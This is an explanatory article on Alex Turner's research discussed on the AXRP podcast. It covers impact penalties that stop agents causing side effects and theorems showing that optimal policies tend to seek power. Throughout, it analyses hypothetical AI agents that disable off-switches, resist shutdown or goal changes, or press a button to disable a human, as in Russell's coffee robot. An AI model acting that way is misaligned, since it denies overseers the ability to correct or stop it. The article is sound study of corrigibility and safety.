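# Alex Turner on AXRP (2021): attainable utility preservation and the power-seeking theorems

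## The 2021 interview and the ideas it assumes

On 25 September 2021 the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) released its eleventh episode, in which Daniel Filan interviewed Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University under Prasad Tadepalli. Turner's research analyses artificial agents by the range of goals they could achieve. The conversation covers two of his papers. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, proposes a way to stop an agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), written with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli, proves that in certain environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

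Filan launched the podcast in December 2020 while he was a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). In each episode he discusses published work with a researcher and asks how it might lower the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, one that drastically and permanently reduces humanity's future potential. Turner finished his doctorate in 2022 and later worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon, as Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026).

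Filan and Turner talk as specialists. Filan pauses to explain one technical term, the Q-value, but they move quickly through the rest of the vocabulary and through a decade of argument about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

### Markov decision processes

Both papers describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and represents the agent's goal. The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 that arrives after *t* steps is worth γ to the power *t* now.

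Suppose a robot has to reach a door that is two moves straight ahead, and a vase stands on the square in between. A side aisle, open only at its two ends, leads to the same door in four moves and has no vase. The state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. Moving onto the middle square always breaks the vase. The move that reaches the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

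A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward. To find the optimal policy one can compare Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can get by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over the next state s′, of the highest Q(s′, a′)).

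If the robot first goes straight ahead, it earns 0 on the first move and 1 on the second, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it first turns into the aisle, it earns nothing for three moves and 1 on the fourth, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729. The optimal policy therefore goes straight ahead, over the vase.

An agent that does not know the environment in advance can learn these Q-values. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the usual rule, Q-learning. After each move, the agent computes a target for the Q-value from the reward it has just received and its current estimate for the next state, then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards that target. If it starts from zero and shifts halfway each time, its estimate for the last move to the door goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching 1.

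### The side-effect problem

The robot in the example does what its reward function favours, and it breaks the vase because that function has no term for vases. Making the robot more farsighted does not help. Raising γ to 0.99 brings the two Q-values closer together, at 0.99 and about 0.97, but their order is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the routes tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer either.

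Turner's thesis quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its environment may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage at its task. Here the advantage is 0.171. If the designers had set any penalty larger than that for breaking the vase, the robot would have taken the aisle. But they would have had to think of the vase beforehand, and of everything else in the room as well. In another example from the thesis, a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that. A side effect, in this sense, is a change to the world that the stated goal neither requires nor rules out and that the designers do not want.

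Designers might be able to watch the robot, notice the mistake and fix the reward function. Turner builds this possibility into the problem by treating the setting of goals as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes and follows an optimal policy, and the designers see what happens and supply a better reward function. Turner judges the agent by its performance over the whole game according to the correct reward function, even if nobody had written that function down at the start.

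A correction can come too late in such a game. Suppose the designers now realise that they wanted the vase on a table, and give a reward of 1 for putting it there, which takes three moves. If the vase is whole, the best policy is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the vase is broken, every policy is worth 0. A new reward function changes the rewards for states, but it cannot make an unreachable state reachable again. Turner uses the term "attainable utility" for the most that an agent could achieve for a given goal from its current state. By breaking the vase, the robot reduced its attainable utility to 0 for a goal it had not yet received.

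Turner told Filan that research on side effects could have two uses. The practical one is to build a robot that can work around breakable things without breaking them or needing a list of them. The research might also help people who cannot write down everything they want from a very powerful AI get something fairly good from it while it changes the world only a little. By the time of the interview, he had lost much of his enthusiasm for the second use.

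### Instrumental convergence and its critics

The repeated game assumes that the designers can make their correction. According to an older argument, a capable enough agent would not let them.

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk of the same name, posted on his website Self-Aware Systems, he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. It would not need to value survival or wealth for their own sake to do this, because it can't play chess if it is switched off.

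Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro and gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can advance that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It likewise has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a future self with different goals would not serve the present ones. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people do not normally have a drive to file their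 tax returns, though filing them is useful for many human ends.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claimed that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, and predicted that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue them. He reasoned that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would help them. He supported the claim about usefulness with examples and plausible reasoning, but left open how wide the range of final goals is and which features of a situation make it wide.

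If the thesis holds, correction faces a second obstacle besides the broken vase. The interview uses the term corrigibility for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. It also uses the term inner alignment for the problem of getting a trained system to hold the goal its designers trained it on, rather than another goal that merely fitted the training. Turner's example was an agent whose only goal is to see the colour red. People know how to specify that goal through a webcam, but the trained system might not pursue it.

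In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published a well-known objection to this whole line of thought in Scientific American, titled *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The two went together in primates because intelligence helped their ancestors win rank and mates. But orangutans are highly intelligent and live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun also argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They saw intelligence as a means that will serve whatever goals people set for it.

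This does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom, because neither of them relied on an instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point in an online exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy MDP in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in it has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, though nobody has built hatred, ambition or fear of death into the robot.

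Russell's "however small" holds if pressing the button takes no time or the robot does not discount at all. Otherwise, the decision depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the coffee is one move away and worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off first. Fetching the coffee immediately is worth 1 − *p*. If pressing the button takes one move and works immediately, pressing and then fetching is worth γ, so the robot presses when γ is greater than 1 − *p*. With *p* at 0.05, a robot with γ = 0.99 presses and a robot with γ = 0.9 does not.

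LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. He argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. He also said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, or leave themselves no way to add terms later. Zador thought that attacking people would seldom be the optimal plan outside the toy example, because people retaliate. Russell replied that designers put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, and gave the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had maximised clicks and then had to stop. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

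By this stage the dispute had moved far from evolution. LeCun's safeguards are the list of penalties that the side-effect problem makes so hard to complete, and his plan to add terms later is the repeated game, which works only while the damage is reversible and the machine accepts the change. Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not content to run an existential risk at those odds. That seems a fair summary. Russell's example is limited, though, because he designed the environment. One MDP with a button proves that a survival instinct is unnecessary, but not that most goals, in most environments worth worrying about, would lead an agent to press it.

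People still make this argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), in much the same terms as Bostrom, that an agent intelligent enough to create subgoals will work out that it needs to survive.

### From random goals to the structure of environments

Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, recalls in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that he spent the summer of 2019 in Berkeley trying to prove instrumental convergence before anyone debated it in public. He had nothing ready to send when the debate began on 26 September. He found it badly confused, even where he agreed with Russell and Bengio. He also thought LeCun and Zador asked a good question, which was why the objective must reward seeking power when people choose the objective. He thought the participants should have chosen a specific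 environment, stated their beliefs about the agent's likely goals, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal.

He had come to that framing through work on side effects. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in the earlier paper, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. Turner had Omohundro's drives in mind from the start, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* presented AUP as a step towards neutralising several of them, including self-protection and resource acquisition. In the paper's experiments, the method worked even though the other goals were random reward functions, which contained no information about vases or anything else that people value. Turner, again as TurnTrout, later wrote that two years earlier he would have thought such a result "nuts", and that if it was so surprising, something was wrong with the field's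 models of reinforcement learning environments.

Filan asked Turner why keeping the ability to do random things should have any connection with what people care about. Turner said that when he wrote the AUP paper in 2019, he "had no idea" of the answer on a formal level. He did have the intuition that an agent's ability to do one thing often rises and falls with its ability to do another. If the agent dies, it can do neither, and if it becomes faster, it can probably do both better.

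While the vase is whole, the robot in the vase room can still bring about every arrangement of the room with a whole vase and, by breaking it, every arrangement with a broken one. Once the vase is broken, only the arrangements with a broken vase remain possible. Leaving aside the time each plan takes, no goal about the final state of the room is easier to achieve after the vase breaks, and many are harder. This is because of which states can be reached from which, whatever the goal, so breaking the vase can make both a random goal and the designers' unwritten goal harder to achieve in that room.

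Turner looked for a general explanation. As usual, he started with the smallest example that still confused him, drawing small MDPs and asking what AUP would do in each. He soon saw that explaining why unrelated goals lead to the same conclusion about the vase would also explain why they lead to the same conclusion about staying switched on, which is instrumental convergence. For a time he suspected that there was no deep explanation, only a collection of empirical facts. For about a year, he returned to the problem roughly every three months but couldn't get beyond special cases, until he found the right form for the general result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* takes up the question his random goals had raised, which is whether dying is suboptimal for the agent under most possible goals, and what the environment would have to be like for that to be true.

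## 2018 to 2020: penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

AUP replaces a list of forbidden side effects with a single penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner developed the idea in 2018 and tested it in small simulated worlds with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli in *Conservative Agency* (2019).

### The penalty

The designers supply the reward function for the task, R, and a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. The goal they really want need not be among them. In the first experiments, the auxiliary functions simply gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learns Q-values for each auxiliary goal, and it must have a no-op, an action of doing nothing, to compare other actions with. The penalty for action a in state s is

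Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, no-op)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, no-op)|,

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is usually the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for the no-op. Dividing by it is necessary because the size of a reward is arbitrary, and doubling every auxiliary reward would otherwise double the penalty without changing any of the goals. After the division, the penalty is a fraction of what the agent could have achieved by waiting. The parameter λ sets how much that fraction counts against the task reward.

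In the vase room, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to put the vase on the table, which takes three moves, and γ is 0.9. If the robot waits for one step first, the reward arrives on the fourth move and is worth 0.729. If it steps into the aisle, it has to step out again, so the reward arrives on the fifth move and is worth 0.656. If it goes straight ahead, the vase breaks and the value is 0. Dividing each action's difference from waiting by 0.729 gives a penalty of 0.1 for stepping into the aisle and 1 for going straight ahead.

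The 2019 experiments used λ = 0.67. Excluding the last move, which ends the task on both routes, the penalty is 0.67 for the direct route and about 0.2 in total for the three moves along the aisle. The difference is larger than the direct route's 0.171 advantage before the penalty, so the robot takes the aisle. A random auxiliary goal would work less directly, through whatever rewards it happened to give to states with a whole vase.

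AUP penalises an agent only slightly for changes it can soon undo, such as sliding a crate aside, but can penalise it heavily for wedging the crate in a corner. Turner's thesis proves that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996 and k = 5, this bound is about 5 out of a possible 250.

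Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, every auxiliary value falls to 0. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so the net reward is 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never goes to the goal.

The thesis later derives a more exact meaning for λ in a related game, where the designers have a fixed chance p of revealing the true goal at each step. In that game λ is the odds of correction, p/(1 − p), so a λ of 0.67 corresponds to a chance of about 40% per step. As p approaches 0, λ also approaches 0, though the thesis mistakenly says that it grows without limit.

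### Choosing what to compare with

An impact penalty needs a baseline situation to compare with the results of the agent's action. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but then the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and may try to prevent them.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using this baseline solves the problem with the clock but creates another. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to the rubbish. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalised for its impact for as long as the vase stays intact. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty.

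AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now in the agent's current state, so doing nothing always has a penalty of 0. Once the robot has rescued the vase, the intact vase is part of the default and adds no further penalty.

AUP also penalises increases in ability. Designers would not mind if the agent became better at the goal they really want, but they also need to be able to give it that goal. If people are about to switch an agent off, hiding from them preserves its ability to do almost anything. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty based on absolute differences does, because it counts the abilities the agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

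This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step, and the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch on one of its first two moves. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Turner and colleagues put the Q-value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because Q-values assume optimal action afterwards, which here means disabling the switch on the next move. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is 1. After scaling, and with λ at 0.67, it reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.003.

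The remedy is a rollout, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to simulate the action followed by several no-ops, and compares the result with doing only no-ops from the start. The agent is still on in the first simulation, with an attainable utility of about 250, and off in the second, with 0, so the penalty is now about 250.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, tiny environments in which an agent moves between squares for at most 20 steps. Each has one characteristic side effect:

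- In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- In Damage, a person paces across the path and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome is to let itself be shut down.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and can then put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is on its way to a person and the agent can block it.

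The default setting used 30 random auxiliary goals. The main comparison was with relative reachability, an earlier method from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. That method penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than under the inaction baseline, but doesn't penalise it for making them easier to reach.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
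| AUP with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

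Most of the failures follow from the design choices. The version with the inaction baseline puts the vase back on the belt, the version with the starting-state baseline blocks the pallet, and the version that ignores increases disables its off-switch. Model-free AUP, which learns by trial and error without simulating the future, also disables the switch, because it receives only the penalty of 1.

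The table is better evidence for using the stepwise baseline and absolute differences than for measuring attainable utility. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two choices, though they did not run it that way. They saw AUP's advantage as needing less computation. Relative reachability has to estimate how easily the agent can get from every state to every other, while AUP needs Q-values for only a few goals, and five random goals were enough in Options.

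In his thesis, Turner checked whether an agent could still serve a goal it receives later, which passing these tests does not directly show. He let agents act for ten steps in two of the worlds, Options and Damage, and then scored them on 1,000 random goals. The AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 780 of the goals in Options but only 493 in Damage, no better than chance, and Turner could not explain the difference. On the goal the designers had in mind, reaching the target without the side effect, AUP had a large advantage in both worlds.

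### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved from the gridworlds, which had dozens of states, to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green patterns elsewhere don't affect its reward, and it can wreck them just by walking past. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

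Assigning random rewards to billions of states would have made the auxiliary Q-values far too hard to learn, so a neural network supplied the only auxiliary reward. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could attain, before training on the task with the AUP penalty while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. This version divided the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals and left out Scale.

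AUP's clearest success was on a building task in which new yellow cells kept appearing at random. It earned 111% of the reward of an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm and caused 39% of the side effects. On an easier version without the random cells, it caused 27.8% of the side effects and also earned slightly more reward. AUP did less well on the other two tasks. When there were more green patterns to avoid, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it matched the ordinary agent's reward but prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

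On those two weaker tasks, an agent with a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better than AUP did, though it earned less reward. Once random cells appeared, that agent usually earned no reward. This is the clock problem on a larger scale, and AUP's choice of baseline helped most here.

A single auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and Turner's thesis still lists this as unexplained. The agents learned one game from scratch, and the main scores come from levels they had trained on.

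### Wind, sushi and the meaning of doing nothing

In the interview, Filan pressed Turner on a case in which the stepwise baseline fails. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving the door open, and closing it counts as a change.

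Turner pointed out that rollouts make this worse. When the agent considers opening the door, it simulates doing nothing afterwards, predicts that the vase will break, and receives a penalty even if it plans to close the door. If it then closes the door, it receives a second penalty for saving the vase, so it is penalised more than if it had left the door open.

Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But the baseline also brings back the incentive to undo good results. Filan's example was an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, to keep the world the same. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, adds that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

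Turner had wanted the stepwise baseline to account for people's reactions. If people would respond to an action by correcting the agent or shutting it down, that response becomes part of the new default and enters the penalty. But the baseline treats a person's response and a gust of wind alike. Filan suggested that an agent could offset the effects of wind but respect people's choices, or offset the effects of its intermediate steps but not those of its final goal. Turner thought either might work in practice, but he expected both to become messy in general and open to exploitation in unusual cases.

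Some environments have no harmless way of doing nothing. Turner imagined an agent that moves down a branching tree and gives up some options at every fork. He expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on what people really want. The no-op makes sense when the agent can wait for correction, because it keeps the important options open.

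That suggested that, where no default exists, one could use the policy that maximises the agent's power, meaning its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a world with crates and corners, this policy would go around the crate. Filan objected that in the real world it would gather resources, which is hardly inaction, and suggested a policy that maintains power instead. Turner thought that was probably better, but saw that both would fail a test with a sushi conveyor. In this test, an agent with no task stands beside a belt carrying sushi that will fall off the end. It should leave the sushi alone, but a default that protects options would have it save the food. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes a meal away from a person because eating it would rule out future tasks involving the food.

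### Whose abilities?

Filan also asked why AUP measures the robot's abilities rather than its owner's. A broken vase matters because its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner said that convenience was a large part of the reason, since designers know which actions the robot can take, while a person's possible actions are hard to list or measure. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they want, there is a limit to how much they have lost. He admitted that the robot's abilities can differ from its owner's, since it might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

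Later papers repeat this criticism. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) faults both AUP and relative reachability for taking the agent's perspective, and proposes an objective based on human empowerment instead. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and puts avoiding harm to the person in the agent's care ahead of the agent's other aims. Both approaches have to model people, the difficulty Turner had avoided.

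Filan raised a related worry about random goals. In a room full of air, a goal could depend on the position of every molecule, and preserving the ability to achieve such goals would have little to do with what people care about. Turner proposed writing the auxiliary goals in the same terms as the main goal, which would probably refer to objects. AUP therefore needs some information about the kinds of things human values concern.

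### Why Turner gave up on it for powerful systems

None of this ruled out AUP for a household or factory robot, but Turner had several reasons for losing hope in it for very powerful AI.

One reason was competition. Turner asked Filan to imagine a perfect knob for setting how much impact an AI may have. Every company with such a system would gain by turning the knob up a little. Because many companies would be deciding independently, the most reckless would set the level of risk for everyone, and he expected somebody to turn it too far.

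AUP also changes only the reward function that designers write down, so it does not address inner alignment, which Turner considered the more pressing problem. He had come to doubt the approach of giving an AI an objective to maximise over outcomes, because he thought very few objectives would lead to an acceptable result.

Turner thought that for a system capable of taking control from people, the penalty should target power more than side effects such as broken vases. One possibility was to penalise an agent for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal, while still letting it do the task. He leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to do this.

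The same limits apply to corrigibility. In Correction, the AUP agent accepts shutdown, as its designers would want, because it would be off by default and staying on would raise its abilities. But a corrigible system must also not manipulate people into leaving it on, and AUP discourages manipulation only where it is a means of gaining power. Turner had once considered a stronger version, whose default was to press a button asking engineers to inspect its plan and then wait for a month or two. If they would have shut it down, it would be penalised heavily for any power it gained by going ahead. He had not pursued this for some time. He said "I don't think you should call an AUP agent corrigible", at least if it is capable enough.

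AUP depends on corrigibility from some other source. Turner agreed that if people can never supply the correct goal, the agent will keep doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) later used a version of the penalty as one of an agent's five ranked objectives: defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, limit impact and do the task. The weights are far enough apart that, in the situations the proof covers, success at the task cannot make up for a safety violation. The impact objective adapts AUP to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. It averages how much the agent's expectations for a set of auxiliary scores change when it acts.

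Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, where the agent can act, shut itself down or wait for approval, the optimal agent waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. The design is consistent with Turner's view that limiting impact is not enough, and even the off-switch has its own objective. But the proof does not address the old difficulty about doing nothing, because the no-op in this game leaves the world exactly as it was. Nayebi's auxiliary scores also measure the state itself, whereas Turner's Q-values measure what the agent could achieve from it. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly, but the impact term for open-ended actions, such as controlling a robot or writing code, is still unfinished.

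Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to supervising AI agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with the judgements of several overseers and compare each proposed action with a cautious default.

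## 2019 to 2021: the theorems on optimal policies and power

AUP worked with random goals, and Turner wanted to know why. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* explains that some actions leave an agent with so many more options than others that they are optimal for most goals. An early version covered only certain neutral distributions of goals. Turner and colleagues published much more general results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

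### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner told Filan that everyday language supports this, since the French word *pouvoir* is both a noun meaning "power" and a verb meaning "to be able to". In an MDP, the agent's attainable utility for one goal is the optimal value of its state, V*. POWER averages this over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

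The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per future step. At γ = 0.9, the future steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the factor is 1/9. Without this factor, the values would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The paper works out POWER for three states when every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the results are:

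- **A dead end: 0.50.** The agent gets the same reward at every step, and a random reward averages 1/2.
- **A partial choice: about 0.59.** The agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but must come straight back from a visit. On every other step it can take the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the steps between, it is back in the original state, which averages 1/2. Weighted by the discount rate, this comes to (2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2)/1.9.
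- **A free choice between two states: 0.67.** The agent moves to the better state and stays there, so it gets the higher reward at every step.

In simple deterministic worlds, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary. In one of their examples, the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

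POWER also connects the two papers. In his thesis, Turner analyses the game in which designers reveal the true goal later. He proves that until they do, the best policy trades off the average reward under the plausible goals against the agent's POWER at the moment it learns the true one. If all states are equally good on average, only POWER matters. He warns that an agent maximising its own POWER may stop people from correcting it.

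### What "most" means

POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal rewards the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. To draw general conclusions, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare options that did not depend on choosing the right distribution of goals.

The theorems consider all the variants of a reward function made by swapping which states get which rewards. These variants form the function's orbit. In the paper's sense, "most" goals favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its variants strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. The same definition works for distributions of goals. Turner clarified in the discussion of *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* that the results on optimal actions hold for every distribution, while the results on POWER need bounded rewards so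 that the average exists.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and has to stay wherever it goes. Its goal gives a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 for every other state. The goal's orbit has five variants, each with the 1 on a different one of the five states. Shutting down is optimal for one variant, the original goal, while entering a room, which keeps the robot running, is optimal for three. In the last variant the 1 is on the hallway, which the robot has to leave, so all its choices are equally good.

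If the five rewards are all different, there are 120 variants. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four end states in 30 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 90.

The proofs work by swapping rewards between outcomes. If shutdown is strictly best for a goal, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the first room produces a variant for which entering that room is strictly best. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so two different goals never turn into the same variant. One swap therefore guarantees only that the variants favouring shutdown don't outnumber those favouring a room. The three-to-one majority comes from having three rooms to swap with. The paper leaves open whether more available swaps make the tendency stronger in general, but Turner told Filan that he had since proved numerical bounds, under which the vast majority of a goal's variants can favour keeping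 control.

Proposition 6.6 applies this reasoning to POWER. If the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of goals, at any discount rate. A "future" is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set includes a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. The free choice includes a copy of the partial choice, plus the future in which the agent moves to the neighbouring state and stays there.

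The theorems don't give the probability that an agent will have a particular goal. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Swapping the 3 with the value of some other state gives an agent that avoids shutdown, but the original agent still acts on its own values. He compares it to a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. We can write down the reversed preferences, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have had them. Thorstad is right that turning a count of variants into a probability requires a further assumption about how agents get their goals, which the theorems don't include.

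### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. If the futures after one action include a copy of the futures after the other, and the agent can reach the states involved only through those two actions, then the action with more futures tends to be optimal. Under a similar condition, which rules out returning to the starting point after the more limiting action, the action with more futures also tends to lead to more POWER. Both results hold whether the agent is shortsighted or farsighted.

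Turner's example in the interview is a trip to buy groceries. Before leaving, you can phone a friend and ask for a lift, or phone and say "I hate you, get out of my life". After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done after asking for a lift, except be driven around by your friend. Staying on good terms therefore never leaves you worse off, whatever you want from the shops, and it helps with some goals.

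Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition also covers a robot in a room with a vase, since breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options. This answers Turner's earlier question of why random goals protect the vase.

The condition is hard to meet because the two sets of futures have to match exactly, step for step. An action that breaks a vase but also saves time may fall outside the proposition. Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He suspected that changing one transition probability by 0.0001 would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but he had no proof.

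### Where farsighted agents end up

The requirement is easier to meet for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, which may be a single state or a cycle of states that it repeats forever.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such endings. If the larger set includes a copy of the smaller, and the endings in these sets share no states with the agent's other endings, then average-optimal policies tend to finish in the larger set. Many environments are regular enough to meet these conditions. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its possible endings divide into three matching groups, one for each room.

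The theorem implies (Corollary 6.14) that, for most goals, an average-optimal agent will not end up in any one particular state where it could stay forever, provided it has at least two other such states to choose from. It may still pass through that state. A robot that can idle in the centre of a room will probably not idle there for good, but it may well cross that spot on its way elsewhere. An agent cannot leave shutdown, though, so if it tends to end up somewhere else, it must tend to avoid shutdown altogether.

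The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but replacing the usual score with arbitrary goals. Pac-Man can go left into a ghost and die, which leads to one final screen, or go right and survive, which leads to thousands of possible endings. In the interview, Turner imagined an agent whose goal is to die to this ghost. Swapping the reward for that ending with the reward for dying on level 53 makes it optimal for the agent to survive until level 53. The same swap works with many other later endings, so staying alive is optimal for more goals than dying is, even though hardly any of those goals resemble the real score.

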